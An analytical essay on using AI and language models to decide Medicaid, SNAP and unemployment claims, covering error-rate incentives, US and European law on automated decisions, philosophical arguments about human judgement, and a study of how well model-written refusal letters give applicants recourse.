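Agencies will soon have to make many more judgements in Medicaid cases. From January 2027, the 2025 budget law will require many adults on Medicaid to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month. It exempts people who are "medically frail", including those with a "serious or complex medical condition".

Checking 80 hours of work against payroll records is easy to automate. Maryland is leading a project to develop and test AI tools for verifying work in Medicaid and food assistance, according to the Washington Examiner's *Maryland looks to AI as SNAP rules tighten*. Other states have chatbots that answer questions about Medicaid eligibility.

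The exemption is much harder. Suppose a woman has migraines that put her in bed for six days a month. A state could check her medical bills against a list of diagnoses and exempt her if migraine was on the list. That would be quick, but it would replace the standard with a rule that missed anyone who couldn't afford to see a doctor. A language model could instead read her own account and her doctor's letter and recommend an exemption. It would then have to judge whether her migraines were serious enough, and two models might well disagree.

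### Why refusing can be cheaper than guessing

States are in a hurry to find SNAP errors because of the same budget law. The federal government has always paid the full cost of SNAP benefits. From 1 October 2027, most states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of it. Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Reports a Farm Bill* (2026) sets out the schedule:

| State's payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
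|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to 7.99% | 5% |
| 8% to 9.99% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

A state with the fiscal 2025 national rate of 10.62% would be in the top band. Each state's share for fiscal 2028 will depend on the lower of its 2025 and 2026 rates. After that, it will depend on the rate three years earlier, so mistakes a state makes now, in fiscal 2027, will affect its share for 2030. A Senate committee has approved a bill that would delay the start by a year, but the House version would not.

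Small changes in a state's payment error rate can cost it a great deal. Colorado's rate was 10.09% in fiscal 2025, and Bergh and Rosenbaum (2026), in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families*, estimate that the state would owe about $210 million a year. This implies total benefits of roughly $1.4 billion. If Colorado's payment errors had been $1.4 million lower, its rate would have been 9.99% and its bill about $140 million, a saving of about $50 for each dollar of error avoided.

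Oddly, the law also grants a delay to states whose rate is at least 13.33%. Georgia, at 15.21%, would therefore owe nothing in fiscal 2028, while New Jersey, which cut its rate from 14.33% to 6.86%, might owe $100 million.

A state can lower its payment error rate by paying the correct amounts, but also by refusing doubtful claims, because wrongful refusals don't count towards that rate. The case and procedural error rate does cover refusals, but states face no comparable penalty for it.

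In an invented example, 100 families apply for $200 a month and have trouble proving their income. Eighty are eligible for the full amount and 20 for nothing. One office accepts the income they report. Another demands payslips, which stops all 20 ineligible families but also 30 eligible ones whose employers pay cash or don't answer letters.

| | Accept their word | Demand payslips |
|---|---|---|
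| Eligible families paid | 80 | 50 |
| Ineligible families paid | 20 | 0 |
| Eligible families refused | 0 | 30 |
| Wrong decisions | 20 | 30 |
| Payment error rate | 20% | 0% |

The second office makes more mistakes, but has a perfect error rate. The budget law would reward it.

Demanding proof can help families too. A rent receipt may increase a family's benefit, and proof can prevent overpayments, which families usually have to repay even if the agency caused them. But overpayments made up 9.28 points of the national error rate and underpayments only 1.33, so a state trying to lower its rate has much more to gain from finding overpayments.

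In response to the law, 16 of the 39 state agencies that APHSA surveyed in spring 2026 were introducing tools to flag high-risk cases, and 32 were using or considering AI or automation to reduce errors. Twenty-nine were relying less on applicants' own statements or considering doing so, and 15 said they had put less emphasis on paying benefits on time.

Arizona's enrolment fell by 55% in a year, leaving more than 400,000 fewer people with benefits (Fortune, 2026), though the law's incentive wasn't the only cause. The state blamed its difficulties with new federal requirements, including extra checks and a surge in phone calls. According to KJZZ (2026), the agency had also lost about a third of its eligibility workers in a year, and its efforts to reduce errors, such as accepting fewer unsupported statements about income, led to more refusals. Nobody has separated the effects of these changes.

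Arizona's workers have some discretion to accept imperfect proof. The Arizona Department of Economic Security (2026) tells them to use its "best available information" procedures if someone can't provide a document or the file already supports a reasonable decision. A caseworker could use these procedures to help someone whose former employer had gone out of business. But if the caseworker approves a payment by mistake, it may count against the state, while a wrongful refusal won't.

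### A simulation of AI case review

If AI could find errors cheaply, states might have less reason to turn people away. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated three ways for experienced staff to check cases after a caseworker's preliminary decision but before payment. The simulation used federal quality-control records, in which auditors had already found the errors.

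In the first approach, a statistical model ranks cases by their risk of error, and reviewers search parts of the riskiest files. In the second, a language model reads every file and flags specific problems, such as a wage that doesn't match a payslip. The third combines them. Reviewers check the flags in order of risk, then search the riskiest of the unflagged files.

Chohlas-Wood assumed, without running a language model, that one would flag 80% of the errors visible in a file and that 80% of its flags would point to real errors. Checking a flag would take five minutes and, if the error was real, fix it 80% of the time. Searching one part of a file without a flag would take ten minutes and fix any errors there half the time.

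Twenty-seven jurisdictions started at or above 6%. Under these assumptions, the combined approach brought 26 of them below that threshold, risk scores alone 25, and AI flags alone 19. In the 25 jurisdictions where both the combined approach and risk scores alone succeeded, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much reviewer time.

AI flags alone did worst because a language model can't find a job that the applicant never mentioned. In California, the flags quickly brought the error rate below 6%, but in Massachusetts reviewers ran out of flags before the rate fell that far. AI flags alone could bring between 14 and 27 jurisdictions below 6%, depending on which kinds of error the model could detect.

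Much of the cost advantage follows from the assumptions. A reviewer who checks 12 flags an hour would fix about 7.7 errors (12 × 0.8 × 0.8). A reviewer without flags could search six parts of files an hour, and would fix only three errors even if every part contained one. The combined approach stayed cheaper in most places when Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions one at a time, including the speed of checks and the quality of the risk scores. But nobody knows whether a real model would be right about 80% of its flags, so a state would first have to test one on real files.

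The simulation also leaves out the cost of building the system, and its data don't show whether reviews would delay payments or lead to more demands for documents. Chohlas-Wood recommends measuring both in any real trial. An agency could also have the model check refusals before they go out, as carefully as it checks approvals. This would not improve the agency's payment error rate, but it might find some of the 30 families in the example above.

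### Who may decide in the United States

US law limits how far states can use these systems beyond flagging. Since 1939, states have had to hire unemployment insurance staff on merit. Early reports had blamed late payments on political appointees, and President Roosevelt complained of "incompetent and politically dominated personnel". Congress added a similar requirement for food assistance in 1977. Public employees hired this way are called merit staff.

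For SNAP, federal regulations allow only merit staff to interview applicants and certify them as eligible. A study for the Food and Nutrition Service took this to mean that a worker must make the final decision on every case. On that reading, a model may prepare the file but may not approve or refuse an application. Under the service's 2025 memo, a state also needs federal approval before it uses AI. The state must explain how it will limit bias, monitor accuracy and audit individual actions if somebody appeals. For the simpler bots the memo lists, a state only has to notify the service.

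Preparing a case is hard to separate from deciding it. In separate guidance, the USDA Food and Nutrition Service bars non-merit data-entry staff from filling in any field that could affect eligibility. Yet Georgia's bot fills in renewals, which a merit worker then reviews. If the worker has two minutes for each renewal, they will probably leave the bot's entries unchanged.

Ho and colleagues show that guidance on unemployment insurance is inconsistent about what computers may do. In 2021 the Labor Department reserved four activities for merit staff: advising claimants on their eligibility, analysing facts to reach a decision, making the decision, and supervising the people who do this work. It also banned automated findings of fraud. Read literally, these rules would prohibit a chatbot that tells a worker whether a pay cut justifies quitting, and perhaps even a system that analyses the file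 for an adjudicator. But a 2012 handbook accepts that some states let computers decide limited issues, such as whether a claimant is available for work, as long as the facts lead to only one conclusion. Otherwise an adjudicator must step in.

Under that test, a computer could deny benefits to a claimant who says they aren't looking for work and have no reason for not looking. It couldn't decide the case of the 29% pay cut, because reasonable adjudicators could disagree about it. The test fits the distinction between rules and standards quite well. But a language model can write a confident explanation for one conclusion when the facts support two, so somebody else would have to decide which cases have only one.

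These requirements may loosen. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026) announced a review of the merit-staff requirement and invited states to propose trials in which other personnel certify applicants. The memo doesn't mention AI, but in such a trial a state could have a contractor's employees approve a model's drafts. These employees would lack the protection from political pressure that merit hiring was meant to provide.

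### The right to a hearing

The US Constitution gives welfare recipients a different kind of protection, the right to a hearing before their payments stop. The Supreme Court established this in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), after New York had stopped people's payments following an internal review and offered a full hearing only afterwards. Recipients must also get notice of the reasons and a chance to speak in person and question witnesses against them. The Court thought written statements weren't enough, partly because many recipients couldn't write well enough to explain their case. An impartial official who didn't make the original decision must then decide the case based on the evidence and give reasons.

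*Goldberg* requires review, and the Court plainly had a human reviewer in mind, but the ruling doesn't forbid a model from making the first decision. Its protection is also limited. The case was about people who already received welfare, and in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a full hearing. Under *Mathews*, courts weigh the person's interest, the risk of a wrong decision, the value of extra safeguards and the burden on the government.

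Ho and colleagues argue that an agency can't know the risk of a wrong decision unless it has measured how often its system errs. They conclude that using AI without evaluating it probably violates due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. This is a sensible reading of *Mathews*, and it would protect people who never appeal. But it is an argument about what courts should hold. An agency with a good evaluation could also meet the requirement without involving a caseworker.

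A right to be heard also means little if applicants cannot reach the agency. Missouri required SNAP applicants to complete an interview, but its call centre was so overloaded that callers abandoned 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue. Nearly half of all refusals were for procedural failures such as a missed interview. In *Holmes v. Knodell* (2024), a federal judge ruled that this violated due process. In *Due Process on Hold*, Daw, Pache and Zhou (2026) believe it was the first such ruling against an operational system like a call centre. They point out that people who give up waiting usually call again, which makes the queue longer. An AI tool that sent thousands of extra requests for documents could cause the same problem, even if each request was reasonable.

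### Officials who stop listening

Courts in Britain and other common-law countries also allow officials to adopt a policy on how to use their discretion, but not to apply it so rigidly that they refuse to consider an exception. Lawyers call such a refusal fettering discretion.

The leading British case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970). A ministry gave grants for new equipment but had a policy of refusing them for items costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords allowed the policy because the ministry had considered the company's arguments. Lord Reid said that an authority could have a policy as precise as a rule if it was "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say".

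This principle does not forbid automation or decisions by a model, but it makes it risky for an agency to order its staff to accept every recommendation, since nobody could then act on a new argument. A language model complicates this because it can read the argument and change its answer, so an agency could claim that it was still considering new arguments through the model. That claim would be weak if the model were instructed to reject anything outside a list, and stronger if the model could refer unusual cases to an official with the power to depart from policy.

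The non-fettering rule also protects only the discretion that a statute gives officials. If parliament replaces the word "unreasonable" with a 20% threshold, officials have no discretion for the rule to protect.

### European and British rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation comes closest to a ban. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a benefit clearly qualifies. But the article makes exceptions for explicit consent, for contracts, and for decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards, so a country can allow automated benefits decisions by passing such a law.

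Germany has done so in two ways. Its general law on administrative procedure allows full automation only where a legal provision permits it and the official has no discretion or margin of judgement, so a model could not decide a question like the pay cut on its own. Its law on social benefits is looser and allows full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case.

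An agency can't necessarily avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a person make the final decision. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a company calculated credit scores and banks decided whom to lend to. The EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. By the same reasoning, a benefits recommendation that caseworkers almost always follow could count as an automated decision.

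The EU AI Act doesn't forbid a model from deciding benefits cases. It treats AI systems as high-risk if they evaluate eligibility for essential public benefits, or grant, reduce or revoke them. The agency must assign people with the training and authority to oversee the system, and they must be able to override it, but the Act doesn't require them to approve each decision. People affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. A tool that only does narrow preparatory work, such as sorting documents, may not count as high-risk if it doesn't profile people.

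As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but gave older systems that public authorities already used until August 2030. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main date to December 2027 at the latest, so an agency has to check which date applies.

Britain has moved further from a ban. Since 1998, its social security law has allowed a computer to make benefits decisions if an official is responsible for its operation. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22. It permits most significant automated decisions, provided that people are told about them and can give their side, contest the result and get a human to intervene. The human review comes after the decision, and the person has to ask for it.

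The 2025 Act keeps a stricter rule for sensitive information such as health data. A solely automated decision that relies on such information needs explicit consent or a legal basis that serves a substantial public interest. This rule would usually cover a claim for disability benefits but not one about a pay cut. The Act also treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so a model's refusal may still fall under these rules if a caseworker approves it without reading the file.

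## If the decisions are equally accurate, does it matter that no person made them?

Suppose that in one state human adjudicators decide benefits claims from workers who quit over pay cuts, and in another a language model decides them alone. Hearing officers would uphold the same share of decisions in both states. In each state, a worker whose pay was cut from $35 to $25 quits, claims benefits and is denied. If the worker denied by the model has a complaint that the other worker doesn't, it can't be about the error rate.

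In *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), a study of US disability insurance, the law professor Jerry Mashaw offered a way to sort such complaints by describing three models of what makes an agency's decisions just.

| Model | What makes decisions just | What the pay-cut worker might ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate administration | The agency finds the facts and applies the law correctly at a reasonable cost | The right answer, soon |
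| Professional treatment | A skilled person uses judgement to serve the client | Someone who asks how they will pay the rent |
| Fair hearing | An impartial person hears both sides and judges who deserves what | A chance to answer the employer in front of someone they might convince |

Mashaw found each model attractive but thought that they compete, so an agency that pursues one tends to lose some of what the others offer. For someone who cares only about accurate administration, the two states are equally just and the cheaper one is better. Any argument for a human decision-maker must therefore rest on the other two models.

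### Judging a case on its own terms

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can meaningfully provide what he calls individual justice. This means assessing each person's case on its merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, draws a similar contrast between predictive algorithms, which rely on facts about populations, and the law's careful evaluation of the individual.

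This is a good objection to a system that sorts people by category. The Australian aged-care tool could consider a daughter's move abroad only through its fixed questions. But a language model can read the whole file, including facts that no form asks about. If the worker attached an email in which the manager promised not to cut pay before December, the model could count the broken promise in the worker's favour.

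If Binns's definition still excludes the model because everything the model does depends on patterns in earlier text, it would also exclude caseworkers. Case managers compare new clients with familiar ones and look for differences that matter morally, according to LSE Review of Books' *Book Review* (2018) of a study of an anti-poverty agency. An adjudicator has to generalise from past cases to know that "budget constraints" is sometimes a pretext.

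A more useful version of the objection is that past cases shouldn't override the facts of the current one. Yao and colleagues found that some language models let this happen by copying the recorded decisions on similar requests, though the largest Claude and GPT models didn't. An agency can therefore test for the problem Binns raises, which doesn't rule out every model that reads the file.

Binns also accepts that individual justice can conflict with consistency, and warns that such justice may be unevenly available if people apply their judgement to only some cases. If an agency gave a caseworker only to claimants who complained, individual justice would go mostly to people who are better able to complain.

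### What a good caseworker balances

*When the State Meets the Street* (Zacka 2017) is about the anti-poverty agency in that review. Bernardo Zacka, a political theorist, volunteered there as a receptionist for eight months. He argues that caseworkers have to be efficient, fair, responsive to people's needs and respectful, and that these demands often conflict.

For example, on Zacka's first morning, the season for help with heating bills was starting and the office had just stopped seeing people without appointments. Many of them had taken time off work to come. A man with two screaming children shouted at him. Zacka felt sympathy and thought of dropping everything to help, then wanted to put the man in his place, and finally told him, "I'm sorry, but I'm just doing my job." That afternoon, a case manager whose client hadn't turned up told Zacka to send her anyone he thought needed to be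 seen. He now had some discretion, and noticed that he could hide it by still saying he was just doing his job.

Zacka thinks that years of such days push caseworkers towards indifference, towards enforcing rules for their own sake, or towards caring for some clients and neglecting the rest. They narrow their idea of the job until they can live up to it. This can happen even to honest, competent and devoted caseworkers. Part of his remedy is to keep different kinds of people in the office, so that stern and soft-hearted colleagues remind each other of what they are missing.

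A model has the advantage that it doesn't get tired or take insults personally, and a long queue needn't reduce the time it spends on each person. But Vredenburgh (2023), in *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, argues that AI systems in government often behave like Zacka's indifferent bureaucrat, and that they can make the moral outlook of a whole agency uniform. Uniformity seems the more serious worry for language models, since an agency can instruct a model to be warm, but the same model would still handle every claim.

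An agency could try to recreate the arguments in Zacka's office by giving several copies of a model different outlooks. That may change only their tone, as it did when Posner and Saran assigned GPT-4o different judicial philosophies. Newer models might do better, but the agency would have to check whether its "stern" and "soft-hearted" copies ever reached different decisions for good reasons.

### Judging the output

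The law professor Eugene Volokh would judge the model by its work and ignore its outlook. His *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) proposes a contest between a program and, say, ten average performers of the same job. A panel of experts marks the results without knowing who produced them. For legal decisions, the panel asks whether each written opinion persuades them that the result is right. In his view, a program that does at least as well as the average person should be given the job, much as a law firm stops checking every brief an associate writes once it makes them a partner.

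Volokh applies the same test to compassion. A machine may be unable to feel compassion, but the panel can score how compassionate its decisions are, and he thinks compassionate decisions are what people need from a judge. He also questions whether anyone could sensibly call a judge bad at judging if its opinions keep persuading them.

This is a strong reply to people who object to machines because they expect bad decisions. But the test leaves out fact-finding, which Volokh treats separately and which takes up much of an adjudicator's time. A panel reading a polished opinion on the pay cut might not notice that nobody had asked whether other workers took it.

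Volokh's imagined judge also writes the best argument for each possible result and chooses the most persuasive one. An employer with a payroll department can supply better material for this than a worker who typed two lines on a phone. A good adjudicator offsets some of the worker's disadvantage by asking the worker questions.

### Does the hurried caseworker pass?

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, another law professor, looks for a principle that would justify a general right to a human decision and doesn't find one. He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead.

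Huq is especially sceptical of appeals to dignity. In a busy welfare office, the claimant may face a powerful stranger who scrutinises their failings, takes a dislike to them and decides within minutes. He suggests that an impersonal machine could be less humiliating. Zacka (2018), in a short account of his book, describes caseworkers who must choose between listening to a client's painful story and cutting it short because the waiting room is full.

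A caseworker who cuts a claimant's story short doesn't meet the standard that defenders of human judgement set for the machine. Those defenders can rightly reply that the hurry is the agency's fault and that more staff would fix it, but an agency choosing today has to compare the model with the staff it can afford. If the model outperforms a caseworker who has three minutes per claim, that doesn't prove three minutes' worth of attention is enough. Volokh's comparison with the average performer is reasonable for accuracy, but it doesn't establish the minimum that a claimant is owed.

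Huq also discusses a case that seems to favour a human decision. Catherine Taylor of Arkansas was refused housing help after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq answers that some people who ask for a human review will have no good case, that reviewers can't always tell which ones, and that wealth and education affect who asks. He points to US criminal sentencing, where the differences between judges grew sharply after they got more freedom to depart from a formula in 2005, almost doubling in some places.

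Two of his other arguments are weaker for unemployment insurance. He says that giving a benefit to an undeserving person may take it from a needy one. That is true of scarce housing, but not directly true of a program that pays everyone who qualifies. He also says that a claimant's new facts are often irrelevant because benefits law lists in advance what counts, but Colorado's list of factors for "unreasonable" is open-ended. Huq replies that a standard, applied often enough, tends to develop into narrower rules that cover most cases, but those rules wouldn't help the worker whose circumstances were new.

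Huq was also writing about systems that predict things, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. He allows that people might have a legitimate complaint if such a system decided a question of "normative reasoning", because it would be the wrong tool. Whether a 29% pay cut is unreasonable is partly a normative question. A language model can at least discuss it, so the complaint applies less to a language model, but Huq's arguments for prediction don't show that it should make the final decision.

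### Someone who can be moved, and someone who can be blamed

Many people would say that the worker is owed an answer from a person. When the worker says, "I told my manager twice that I wouldn't accept it," a person hearing this has also had a boss, might believe them, and will have to defend the decision. In a passage Huq quotes, Mashaw links this to a human need to explain and justify what we do, and says that losing the chance to do so denies our self-worth. The legal scholar T. R. S. Allan goes further and treats participation as part of the law's moral claim to people's allegiance. Huq doesn't find this compelling, but admits he may not have a complete response.

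A language model can change its answer when a claimant makes a good point, so in one sense it can be moved. It can also write that it understands how hard the decision must be, but Volokh concedes that a machine judge can't be sincere. Some claimants who lose would rather get no expression of sympathy than one from a machine.

Others may hope that a person will take pity on them. Huq answers that, by definition, nobody has a right to mercy. An adjudicator in Colorado also has little power to grant it, outside provisions such as good cause for a late appeal. For the pay-cut worker, then, the chance to convince the decision-maker matters most, and a model that responds to arguments can offer some of that.

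Blame is harder to replace, because nobody can discipline a model or call it to a hearing to explain why it disbelieved the worker. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility is lost between an AI system and the organisation around it. They argue that AI doesn't have to cause this, and that where it happens, people designed the technology and the institution in a way that allowed it.

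The history of automation supports them. Robodebt's software was simple, and plenty of officials could have stopped it, but nobody took responsibility for it. An agency could reduce the risk by naming an official who answers for the model's decisions and can suspend it. That official could explain why the model gets 4% of claims wrong. But the worker wants to know why nobody believed them about the objection, and an official who has never opened the file can't answer that. Someone with the power to change the result would have to read the file and listen to the worker when they asked for a review. British law already gives people a right to request this kind of review after many automated decisions. It would provide much of what the fair-hearing model requires without a person making every decision, but only for those who ask.

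Caputo, whose proposals for auditing AI appeared earlier, thinks AI could make officials easier to hold to account. He worries that government has become too complicated for outsiders to follow. Revising one US air-quality limit took three years, drew 700,000 comments and required a 200-page explanation. Caputo suggests that courts, legislators and the public could use AI to search such records and find the assumptions a decision depends on. A group representing benefit claimants could search thousands of anonymised decisions for cases where the agency accepted "budget constraints" without figures.

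Volokh adds that testers can give a machine the same case twice with only the claimant's race changed, which they can't do with a caseworker. But Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, expect AI judges to make the law harder to understand and more alienating. Both could be right, because a system may be easier for auditors to examine than a caseworker and still confuse claimants.

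### When a true reason sends people the wrong way

The letter explaining a decision matters even when the decision is right. Volokh wants machine judges to write more opinions than human judges do, because people have no other grounds for trusting them. He doesn't mind if the reasons don't match the machine's internal process, since people often can't say why they reached a decision either. But a claimant also needs reasons to decide what to do next.

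*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested in November 2026 whether models' explanations help with that. In one case, a family with assets above the $100,000 limit applies for public housing in the US. It also owns a home it could live in, and either fact is enough for a refusal. Gemma-4-12B explained the refusal by citing the assets and the correct regulation. The explanation was true but left out the home, so a family that spent down its savings and applied again would be refused again.

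An explanation gives "recourse", in the paper's sense, if changing some of the facts it cites could reverse the decision without changing what the person asked for. To do this, it must cite at least one changeable fact from every independent reason for the refusal. Suppose one rule bars students without jobs and another bars students who live in dormitories. Citing only the first rule would be enough, because neither rule would apply if the person left the course. The housing family's two reasons have no fact in common, so the explanation has to mention both.

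The experiment used 420 refusals under seven sets of rules, three from US benefits (food assistance, public housing and student aid) and four from software that controls access to computer systems. Conventional software applied the rules, so every decision was correct. Twenty models then explained the refusals, five times for each prompt. The table covers refusals that had several reasons and that the models had to explain in two to four sentences for an official log.

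| Models | Explanations that gave recourse |
|---|---|
| 11 smaller open-weight models | 23% to 70% |
| 4 larger open-weight models | 44% to 97% |
| 4 open-weight models, with reasoning turned on | 89% to 99% |
| 5 commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 92% to 99% |

The best models did well, but their average fell to 84% when a refusal had four or more independent reasons. Across all 20 models, when an explanation fully stated one true reason, 37% of the time the person still could not succeed by acting on what it cited.

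These figures also come from a lenient test, because an explanation passes if any change to the facts it cites would make the request succeed, even a change it never suggests. In another test, 13 models wrote directly to the applicant, and software made exactly the changes they proposed. The request then succeeded for 8% to 56% of explanations, depending on the model. Most of these models were small, so the strongest commercial ones might give better advice.

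Checking whether the reasons were true did little to show which explanations gave recourse. Three models acting as judges gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness, but they rated an explanation that gave recourse above one that didn't only 56% to 62% of the time, when chance is 50%. When GPT-6 Luna judged whether acting on the explanation would work, it rated the one that gave recourse higher 97% of the time. This counts against using persuasion as the only test of a machine's reasons. A panel could be fully and rightly persuaded that the family didn't qualify, and the family would still lose months because of the letter.

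Part of the problem is easy to fix. Telling the 11 smaller models to name every rule that caused the refusal raised them to between 55% and 91%. Giving three of them the software's complete list of reasons raised their average to 95%. An agency that decides by fixed rules should therefore let the software produce the reasons and use the model only to put them in plain words.

The experiment had no letters written by people for comparison, and caseworkers' notices can be bad too, as the SNAP error rates show. The cases were also artificial combinations of facts. In many of the benefits cases with several reasons, no change the applicant could reasonably make would have helped, and the experiment didn't check whether the models' letters included this. People who can't qualify need to know that before they spend months trying.

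When a decision applies a standard, no software can supply the full list of reasons, and the pay-cut worker can't go back and handle the resignation differently. But the same mistake, leaving out a reason, could ruin an appeal. Suppose the model refuses the claim because the worker didn't object and because the cut was reasonable for a failing company. If the letter gives only the first reason, the worker may bring a colleague to the hearing to confirm that they did object, then lose on the question of the company's finances, which they hadn't prepared for.

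### What people think is fair

Claimants may still feel that a machine has treated them unfairly, even if the decision and the letter are both good. In one experiment, people rated the fairness of decisions about policing, school admissions and where to settle refugees. The decision-maker was either a person with full discretion, a machine acting alone, or one of two combinations of person and machine. Fully automated decisions scored lowest. Decisions scored highest when a person was heavily involved and had a machine's prediction to help.

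Part of the difference came from how accurate people thought each method was, so it would probably shrink but not disappear if they knew that the machine was as accurate as the caseworker. None of the decisions concerned benefits, and somebody waiting for rent money might care more about speed than a volunteer in an experiment does.

Some people object to the method itself. In research by Binns and colleagues that Huq cites, some participants thought it unfair for an algorithm to make an important decision from past data at all. Participants worried about arbitrariness, generalisation and indignity. The style of explanation affected how just the decisions seemed to them mainly when they could compare several styles. A claimant normally gets one letter, so a better style of explanation may do little to make an automated refusal feel fair.

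Following public opinion can harm the public. Flint, Michigan, used a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to human decisions in 2018 and found far fewer defective pipes. Opinion can also change quickly. Volokh cites polls in which American approval of in vitro fertilisation rose from 26% in 1969 to 60% in 1978. He expects people to get used to machine judges too, but accepts that if the public never sees them as legitimate, that may be reason enough to reject them.

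The British judge Philip Sales (2025) has warned that government automation could undermine dignity and make the state less responsive to people's circumstances. A higher fairness rating wouldn't show that an agency had avoided either danger. The experiment was designed so that a person really was heavily involved. But when a benefits office writes that "a caseworker reviewed your claim," the claimant can't tell from the letter whether the caseworker spent an hour on the file and called the employer, or spent two minutes and clicked a button.
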